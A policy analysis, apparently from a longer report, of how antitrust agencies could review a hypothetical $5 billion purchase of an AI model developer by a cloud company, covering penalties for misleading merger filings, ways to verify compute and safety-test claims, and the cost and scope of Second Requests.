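In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann looked at about 123,000 deals, of which 60% had no published price. After 2001, deals without a published price rose by nearly 50% relative to deals with one. A company that has to notify the antitrust agencies of a deal loses nothing by announcing the price, because the agencies already know it, but an exempt company that announces it may attract an investigation. Law firms warn their clients of this.

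These studies concern small deals, while the invented purchase is 37 times the current reporting threshold. It is closer to licence-and-hire deals, which escape notification because of their structure. An authority is unlikely to overlook a $17 billion licence that the financial press has covered widely, so investigations should fall less than in these studies, though they may still start too late.

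### Penalties for false, partial and late answers

The European case closest to an AI deal concerns wind turbines. When General Electric (GE) notified its purchase of the blade maker LM Wind Power in January 2017, it said it was not developing any offshore turbine more powerful than its 6-megawatt model. But it was already offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine under the code name Project Vera, according to the European Commission's *Case M.8436* (2019). Nine days after the filing, a customer wrote to the Commission, unprompted, that it was impressed by GE's plans. The case team then asked for internal documents and received more than 350. GE withdrew the notification and refiled with the turbine included, and the Commission cleared the deal.

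The Commission fined GE €52 million in 2019 for negligence. GE argued that the omission had not changed the outcome and that it had relied on its lawyers, but the Commission accepted neither excuse. It also observed that products in development are so secret that the companies are often its only source of information about them, and the same is true of unreleased AI models.

In 2014 Facebook told the European Commission, which was reviewing its purchase of WhatsApp, that it could not reliably match its users' accounts with WhatsApp accounts. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link them. The Commission found that the matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it (*Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017). The clearance stood because the Commission had also assessed the deal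 on the assumption that Facebook could match the accounts. Reviewers of an AI deal could likewise check whether their conclusion would hold if a doubtful answer turned out to be false.

In the largest US case, the Justice Department sued the private equity firm KKR in January 2025 over at least 16 deals. It alleged that KKR had altered documents in its filings for at least eight of them, omitted required documents for at least ten, and failed to file for at least two. For one deal, a partner had marked a section on competitive behaviour for revision before the filing, and a colleague deleted the section.

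KKR agreed in August 2026 to pay $250 million but maintained that it had acted in good faith. The judge approved the agreement two days later (Medina, Whittaker and Lang, 2026, *Private equity firm KKR to pay $250M for alleged HSR Act violations*). The Justice Department's *Stipulation and Order* (2026) leaves the government free to bring other charges. In April, Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Won Access to KKR's Emails With Lawyers* (2026) reported a criminal investigation into whether anyone withheld information on purpose. The European Commission also accused KKR in October over its purchase of the Italian network.

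The Edwards Lifesciences penalties of July 2026 were for failing to file, rather than for giving false answers. Edwards, which makes heart devices, paid $115 million plus later payments for JC Medical, just under the $119.5 million filing threshold at the time, and invested another $25 million in the seller. The FTC alleged that the two payments together made up the price of JC Medical. According to Proskauer, the complaint cites a message from Edwards describing the purchase as "below the threshold! Intentional". A day after completing it, Edwards tried to buy JC Medical's only competitor, but a court later blocked that deal. Edwards paid $10 million in penalties and the seller paid $2 million. Both denied wrongdoing.

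Edwards's pricing may not be unusual. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found that 28–45% more deals fell just below the US threshold between 2001 and 2019 than they expected. But the case has little bearing on licence-and-hire deals. Edwards bought the whole of JC Medical, so only the price was in dispute, whereas Nvidia maintains that it did not buy Groq at all.

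Delay is usually the main penalty for companies that answer late, and it can cost more than any fine. Paramount, which is waiting to complete its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, agreed to pay Warner's shareholders $650 million for each quarter the deal stays open after October 2026, Mondaq reports. The European Commission and the CMA can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of daily turnover on a company that ignores a compulsory request, and knowingly misleading the CMA is a crime.

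### Whether the sums deter

| Case | Penalty | Value of the deal | Penalty as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and WhatsApp | €110 million | $19 billion | 0.6% |
| GE and LM Wind Power | €52 million | €1.5 billion | 3.5% |
| KKR, 16 deals | $250 million | More than $24.7 billion | About 1% |
| Edwards and JC Medical | $12 million | $140 million | 9% |

The deal values for GE and KKR come from Bloomberg's *GE Fined $58 Million as EU Cracks Down on Bad Merger Info* and Outlook Business' *KKR will pay $250 million to settle a US DOJ case*. The smallest deal drew the largest penalty relative to its value because US penalties depend on the number of days in violation, not on the deal's price.

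Civil penalties are a weak deterrent to withholding information in a $5 billion purchase. Suppose the cloud company leaves out of its answers a plan to cut off the developer's three rival customers, closes the deal on 30 December 2027, and the FTC finds the plan two years later. At $53,088 a day, the maximum penalty for one violation would be about $39 million, or 0.8% of the price. If the rivals could not replace the model, the plan would earn the cloud company $36 million a year. Two years of those earnings would exceed the penalty even if the FTC were certain to find the plan, and in practice settlements are well below the maximum. Edwards and its seller could have owed more than $38 million, according to Davis Polk's *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR*.

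European fines could be larger, because the ceiling for each false answer is 1% of the company's turnover. Facebook's fine was about 0.4% of its 2016 revenue, and GE's was about 0.05% of its 2018 revenue. If the cloud company had turnover of €100 billion, a fine at Facebook's rate would be roughly €400 million, far more than the profit from the plan. A fine at GE's rate would be about €50 million, which might be less than that profit.

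A company may not have to bear the cost of its own fine. KKR said its outside law firms would reimburse the whole $250 million, according to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). But the person who signs a false certificate risks prosecution and prison. The European Commission can also withdraw a clearance that rested on false information from one of the parties, and the US agencies can still sue after a deal closes. For a buyer this large, those risks probably matter more than the fines, but all of them depend on someone discovering that the information was false.

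### Six ways to check

| Source | Training compute | Safety testing | Access arrangements | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours used, and roughly what for | Not which tests ran | Price and terms of the chips | The main supplier may be the buyer |
| Outside testers | Little | Results, versions and dates of their own tests | What they could use and publish | They saw only what the developer allowed |
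| Rivals and customers | Rough estimates | Why they chose or left a model | Release dates, response times, refusals | They may gain or lose from the deal |
| Former staff | Abandoned runs, code names | Tests dropped or repeated | Who decided to slow a customer, and why | Grudges, old memories, shares in the target |
| In-house technologists | Whether logs and totals agree | Whether the test supports the conclusion | Whether server logs match the stated limits | They can check only the records they have |
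| Running the model | Almost nothing | How often safeguards fail now | Speed and limits on an ordinary account | The model may have changed since the tests |

Billing records are the best check on compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud suppliers could use billing and basic technical data to measure how much compute a customer used and to tell training apart from serving users. The suppliers could not confirm that a customer ran a particular safety test without seeing its code and data.

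The invented developer spent $600 million on chips in 2026 at $2.50 per chip-hour, so its invoices should cover 240 million chip-hours. Its answers account for 46 million on the main model, 74 million on experiments and failed runs, 2 million on safety tests and 100 million on serving customers. That leaves 18 million chip-hours, nearly two-thirds of what it took to pre-train the main model. The developer says the chips were idle between runs for those hours. The supplier's usage data would show whether that is true. If the chips were in use, the developer may have left out a training run.

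Wollmann used a similar subtraction to estimate unpublished deal prices. US accounting rules require listed companies to report their total yearly spending on acquisitions, so if a buyer spent $60 million on two companies and published a price of $25 million for one, the other cost $35 million. A reviewer could use the same method to spot purchases that a buyer did not mention.

In the invented deal, the supplier is also the buyer, so it shares the developer's interest in a quick clearance. Staff should therefore prefer invoices and usage reports from before the two companies began discussing the sale, and compare them with the payments in the developer's own accounts.

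**Outside testers** can confirm which version of a model they tested, for how long and with what result, but they cannot confirm anything about tests the developer ran alone. Staff should compare the testers' copies of drafts with those the developer submitted.

**Rivals and customers** are the best check on access, because they keep their own records. If the developer's logs show a steady response time for a rival and the rival's logs show that it doubled in March, one set of logs is wrong and an engineer can work out which. The GE case suggests that staff could also ask customers for sales presentations. The banks may have seen some about unreleased models, which staff could compare with the developer's list.

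**Former staff** can explain what the files leave out, such as why the developer dropped two of its 14 planned tests. But they may have an interest in the outcome, since some may have joined a competitor and others may still hold shares in the developer, which would earn them part of the $5 billion only if the deal closed. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI models, recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers in the industry. The US law that protects antitrust whistleblowers mainly covers crimes such as price-fixing, so an engineer who reported a misleading merger filing might have little protection.

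In-house technologists can repeat the compute calculation from the training logs and sit in on interviews with engineers. They can also help staff write control questions, which are questions the agency already knows the answer to. For example, the FTC has had the developer's EU documentation since June, so it could ask for the dates of each training run without mentioning the file. Mismatched dates would give staff reason to check the other answers more closely, but matching dates would not prove those answers right, since a careful company would make sure to be accurate about anything a regulator might already have.

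**Running the model** gives the reviewer evidence that does not depend on anyone's account. Suppose the developer's records show that its model leaked customer data in 1 of 50 attempts, or 2%. An expert working for the FTC then repeats the test 1,000 times on the developer's machines, and the model leaks data 45 times, or 4.5%. Unless the model has changed since the first test, the 2% figure was too low. The developer may still have recorded its result honestly, because 50 attempts are too few to measure the rate precisely.

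The FTC and the developer should agree on the method before anyone sees a result, so that neither can dismiss the result afterwards. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar process for approving new models, in which the regulator sets the requirements and the developer plans an experiment for each. To check access, FTC staff can time the replies to an ordinary paid account, as a trustee would after the deal, but they would need a rival's permission to test through its account.

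## Weighing the burden

The hypothetical cloud company and developer spent five months responding to the FTC's Second Request of 3 May 2027, and checking their answers takes up still more of their engineers' time. FTC staff could have asked for less, but to judge how much less, they need to know what an in-depth review costs and which facts a smaller request would miss. All facts about the two companies are again invented.

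### How often reviews happen, and how long they take

The FTC and DOJ issued 41 Second Requests across 1,944 deals (2.1%) between October 2024 and September 2025, according to their *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. Over the ten years in the report, the share works out at 2.4%. It rises with price, to 2.7% of deals worth between $1 billion and $10 billion (16 of 599) and 21% of deals above $10 billion (4 of 19).

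A Second Request becomes more likely once an agency investigates a deal. A&O Shearman's *Filing Volumes Stabilize and Consent Decrees Return* calculates that 21.7% of the 189 deals the agencies investigated went on to a Second Request. In the price range of the invented deal, 16 of 85 investigated deals did, so by the time the FTC took up the case in March, the chance of a Second Request was closer to one in five than one in fifty.

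The report to Congress does not give the length of reviews, but the law firm Akin estimates it from company disclosures and agency announcements. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) gives an average of 9.1 months for reviews that ended in the first half of 2026 (8.0 months at the Justice Department and 10.4 at the FTC), down from a peak of 13.1 months in the third quarter of 2025. These averages are rough, because Akin counts only 16 outcomes for the half-year and one of its percentages can't come from 16 cases. They also exclude any time after the agency decides whether to sue. Akin advises merging companies, but its finding that reviews are getting shorter doesn't obviously serve their interests.

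*M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), a position paper from the trade group ACT | The App Association, still cites an older, less favourable figure from the law firm Dechert, which found that reviews averaged 12.3 months in 2025, up from 8.1 months in 2011–2016. Many of the reviews that ended in 2025 had begun under the previous administration.

In the hypothetical deal, 304 days pass between the first filing and the earliest closing date. The FTC takes 63 days to send the Second Request, the companies take 151 to answer it, and they agree to wait another 90.

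### What an answer costs

Good figures on the cost of compliance are hard to find. In August 2026 the law firm Wiggin and Dana warned on Mondaq that compliance can cost "millions of dollars in legal fees". The firm gave no source, and law firms have a financial interest in the claim because they earn those fees.

A rough estimate of the burden can start from the number of documents. Weil's *A Merger Plot Twist* reports that Justice Department staff examined more than two million documents from over 80 custodians, or about 25,000 per custodian, in an eight-month review of Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. For the invented deal, this estimate assumes a heavier 60,000 documents for each of 40 custodians, 22 at the developer and 18 at the cloud company. It also assumes 60 reviewing lawyers who each work 40 hours a week, read 50 documents an hour and cost $100 an hour, or $2 a document.

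| | 40 custodians | 12 custodians |
|---|---|---|
| Documents to read | 2.4 million | 720,000 |
| Reading time | 48,000 hours | 14,400 hours |
| Weeks for 60 lawyers | 20 | 6 |
| Cost at $2 a document | $4.8 million | $1.44 million |
| Share of the $5 billion price | 0.10% | 0.03% |

The total leaves out senior lawyers and economists. Even if the real bill were five times as high, it would be less than half a percent of the price, so cost alone is a poor reason to narrow this request. Cost is a better reason in a small deal, since the same 2.4 million documents would cost 3.2% of the price of a $150 million company. In fiscal 2025 the agencies issued four Second Requests on deals worth between $150 million and $200 million.

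Delay costs the companies more than reviewing documents does. If the developer's shareholders could earn 8% a year on the $5 billion, each month of waiting costs them about $33 million. Much of that is a transfer to the cloud company, which keeps the money in the meantime. But the shareholders will still care more about the 14 weeks that a 12-custodian request saves than about the $3.4 million.

Agency staff also have limited capacity to review documents. The FTC's antitrust spending fell from $239 million to $218 million in fiscal 2025, and the Antitrust Division's fell from $272 million to $244 million. Documents that staff don't have time to read before the deadline cost the companies money without helping the review.

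### Why AI developers are a special case

A model developer can be worth billions of dollars with very few employees. The 22 custodians are 11% of the invented developer's staff of 200. At Highspot, a sales software company with roughly 1,000 employees (Bishop, 2026, *Seismic completes Highspot merger, says it will keep Seattle and B.C. sites*), 22 people would be about 2%. The developer's custodians include the engineer who books computing time and the head of safety testing. Both would otherwise be working on the next model.

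The developer paid for 240 million chip-hours in 2026. If its monitoring software recorded each chip's activity once a minute, it logged 14.4 billion readings that year. The readings are easy to copy, and lawyers don't need to check them for privileged advice, but only an engineer can interpret them. The number of documents is therefore a poor measure of the work needed to answer a question about compute.

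Some of the material is also unusually valuable to a thief. Stolen model weights are usable at once, and leaked training code could help a rival build the next model, whereas a leaked sales plan loses its value within a year or so.

Finally, the facts go out of date during the review. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that training methods become six times as efficient each year. At that rate, by the earliest closing date, ten months after the filing, a newcomer could match the developer's model with less than a quarter of the compute needed at the start. Beller, a Justice Department official, has described this happening in a deal between stock photography companies. Advances in AI during the investigation "had a meaningful impact on how we assessed likely competitive effects", according to prepared remarks that Bloomberg saw and the Miami Herald published.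 A shorter review would give the reviewer fresher evidence and save the companies time.

### Does delay harm AI start-ups?

ACT | The App Association, whose members include companies that hope to be bought, argues that delays in merger review do harm even when the agency eventually clears the deal. AI products can fall behind within months, and a start-up that can't pay for computing power may need a larger partner quickly. The group also argues that slow, unpredictable reviews give investors less reason to fund start-ups, because acquisitions account for more than 90% of start-up exits.

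The paper's examples are weaker than its argument. Its four case studies of harm and delay concern a cancer-test company, a travel agency, the cloud software company AccuLynx and the chip-software company Run:ai. None of the four trains its own models as its main business. The European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai in roughly two months, though the paper complains that a reported US investigation never publicly ended. The best example is AccuLynx, whose buyer gave up in December 2025 because the FTC had not finished its review by the merger agreement's deadline.

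The clearance data also suggest that few start-ups face a long review. Of 250 targets with sales below $50 million in fiscal 2025, three got a Second Request. The figures don't separate out AI companies, but a young developer with little revenue would fall in this group. The agencies ended the first waiting period early for 265 deals, compared with three the year before. The paper itself reports that the UK's CMA unconditionally cleared all six AI partnerships, investments and hiring deals it examined between 2023 and 2025.

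High clearance rates do not fully answer the argument, because a cleared deal may still have been delayed too long. Of the 16 outcomes in Akin's data, seven were settlements and two were abandoned deals. The other seven deals closed unchanged, as far as the public record shows, after months of review that brought no visible benefit to anyone. That burden is real, but it fell on seven deals in a period when companies probably reported about a thousand.

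No data set includes the deals that companies never proposed. The trade group says fear of delay pushed buyers towards licence-and-hire deals, and for some it probably did. But a buyer that can avoid review has a reason to do so however fast the review is.

Waiting can be hard on a target that is short of money, because the buyer may not run its business before the waiting period ends. Three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million after one of them let its buyers take over parts of its daily operations too early, according to the FTC and DOJ. While it waits, the hypothetical developer can keep renting chips under its existing contract, but it can't let the cloud company decide what to train on them.

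The trade group wants Congress to set deadlines for completing Second Requests. That would do little to speed up the hypothetical deal, where the companies took half the time to answer. If the deadline ran from the day of the request, a company would benefit from answering slowly. Asking for less information would shorten the companies' response time, which was the longest stage.

### Targeted Second Requests

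On 23 July 2026 the Justice Department said it would return to targeted Second Requests. Staff still issue the full request, but they pick out the custodians, questions and data most likely to settle the case, and the companies answer those first. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Revives Expedited Second Request Review* describes the steps in the department's model agreement. Both companies certify that this "Priority Production" is complete. The department offers a meeting with its leadership within 21 days, and within 14 days after the meeting it chooses one of three outcomes:

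- it closes the investigation;
- it narrows the Second Request in light of what it has learned;
- it requires full compliance.

The companies also save some legal work, because the department accepts a simple list of privileged documents at this stage and can ask for fuller details on no more than 5% of them.

In return, the companies accept terms that apply if the investigation continues. They can't close for 60 days after full compliance, and if the department sues, they can't close until the trial court has ruled. WilmerHale's *A Faster Track to Merger Clearance* (2026) points out that the companies give up some of their strongest leverage, since the department no longer has to choose between rushing to court for an injunction and dropping the case. A 2018 attempt to make such agreements standard largely failed, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Backs Streamlined Merger Clearance Process For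 Transactions Requiring Second Requests*.

Suppose the Justice Department had taken the invented case and asked for 12 custodians first. With six weeks of reading, the companies finish on 14 June 2027 and have a decision by 19 July. If they had answered the full request from the start, they would have finished on 20 September and could have closed on 19 November, so early clearance saves them about four months in the US. If the department instead requires full compliance and the companies stopped work on the other 28 custodians while waiting, they can't close until 24 December, five weeks later than without the fast track. On these dates, and ignoring the other concessions, the fast track saves time on average if the chance of early clearance is above about 22%.

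The companies could avoid the five-week loss by continuing to prepare the full answer, but then they would save much less money. Akin expects many companies to do this and questions how much effort the new process will save them. The FTC has no equivalent model, though Akin says the agency has made more use of its own "quick look" reviews.

The clearest example so far is the merger of Seismic and Highspot, which both sell software for training and equipping sales staff. They announced the deal in February 2026 and completed it on 18 August. The next day the US Department of Justice announced that it had closed its investigation, "reducing the Second Request compliance burden on the merging companies", according to a senior official quoted in MLex's *US DOJ closes investigation into Seismic Software-Highspot merger* (2026).

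The companies had argued that new AI firms would keep the market competitive, so the department first asked for evidence on that point. It also gathered material from outsiders. The Second Request stage lasted three months, while full compliance typically takes six or more, according to WSGR, the law firm that represented Highspot. The department noted that large technology companies had not meaningfully entered the market, but it found that AI firms were growing quickly and putting pressure on the older suppliers. According to an article on Mondaq, the department described this competition in rather speculative terms.

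The case shows that a targeted request can work quickly when one question decides the outcome. It also shows a weakness of such requests, because the first documents the department sought concerned the companies' own defence. In the hypothetical deal, the cloud company would argue that its three rivals could easily replace the developer's model. Staff who asked only about that argument might miss a plan to release new models to rivals three months late, which would be profitable even if very few customers switched. The 12 custodians should therefore include whoever wrote the cloud company's plans for after the deal.

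### Smaller requests and what they miss

The FTC can also reduce its demands without a formal fast track. Each method can miss different facts about an AI developer:

| Method | Training compute | Safety testing | Access arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | One large unreported run | A rare but serious failure | A slowdown of a few days aimed at one rival |
| Tables certified by an officer | Which runs the totals cover | Tests that the company planned but never ran | Who refused a customer, and why |
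| Existing regulatory filings | Failed runs, later stages of training | Results left out of the summary | Prices and private promises |
| Inspection on the developer's premises | Deleted logs | Messages about why a test was dropped | Plans held by the buyer |
| Software-assisted document review | Numerical records, unfamiliar code names | Informal complaints from testers | Plans that avoid the obvious words |
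| Targeted Second Request | Experiments, if customers are the priority | Almost everything, unless safety is the priority | Restrictions short of a full cut-off |

Sampling suits access logs, where the reviewer wants a rate. If staff check 10,000 randomly chosen requests from one rival and find that 2% failed, the true failure rate is very likely within 0.3 percentage points of 2%. They can then compare it with the rate for the cloud company's assistant after the deal.

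Sampling is a bad way to look for a single event. If the 18 million chip-hours that the developer can't account for were one hidden training run among 3,000, a random 5% sample would miss it 95% of the time. Staff should get a complete list of large runs and sample only the small ones.

A summary table can replace thousands of pages of logs with a single page of chip-hours, and an officer's signature makes someone answerable for the figures. But the penalty for a false certificate can be small. The home health company Amedisys agreed to pay $1.1 million over the Justice Department's allegation that it had falsely certified its answers during the review of a $3.3 billion takeover. It would be safer for staff to pick a few lines after the officer has signed and ask for the records behind them.

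Developers can hand over existing filings with almost no effort. The EU documentation in the invented deal was a useful starting point, but its compute figure was 23% too low for the purpose.

**Software-assisted review** could sharply reduce how much the lawyers have to read. Suppose the software marks 300,000 of the 2.4 million documents as likely to be relevant. Reading only those costs $600,000 instead of $4.8 million. Lawyers then read a random 2,000 of the other 2.1 million and find five that the FTC should have had. At that rate, the software has missed about 5,250 relevant documents. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the five are. Five duplicates of a sales report would be harmless, but five messages about an undisclosed model would justify retraining the software and starting again.

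Agencies can use such software too. ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ Antitrust Division's Reported AI Use Raises the eDiscovery Bar* advises companies to assume that the government reads chat transcripts with machine assistance. That eases the burden of a large production on agency staff, but it doesn't reduce the companies' costs.

### Keeping trade secrets safe

The simplest way to protect confidential information is not to request it. Staff need the number of chips, the dates and the utilisation to calculate training compute, but not the training code. National Law Review's *DOJ Revives ‘Quick Looks’ and Issues First Model Timing Agreement* lists avoiding unnecessary disclosure of confidential business information among the benefits of a narrower review.

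If staff need to see sensitive records, they can inspect them at the developer's offices. An expert working for the FTC reads the logs and test records on a machine with no internet connection, and the weights never leave the building. The expert should promise in writing not to work for a competing AI company for an agreed period.

The law already makes the agencies keep merger files confidential, but it does not protect the developer's information from the cloud company, which is a competitor until the deal closes and will remain one if the deal fails. Each company should therefore send its technical answers to the FTC through its own outside lawyers. If the cloud company needs the developer's data to support a claim about savings, a small group of outside advisers can do the calculation and pass on only the total.

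An expert who leaves an inspection without copies may have little to show a judge. So the two sides should agree beforehand that the FTC can take specified extracts and will ask the court to seal them if it sues. In the invented deal, the extracts might be the configuration file and daily chip totals for each large run, and the results of the leak test. They would come to perhaps forty pages, and the code and weights would stay on the developer's machines.
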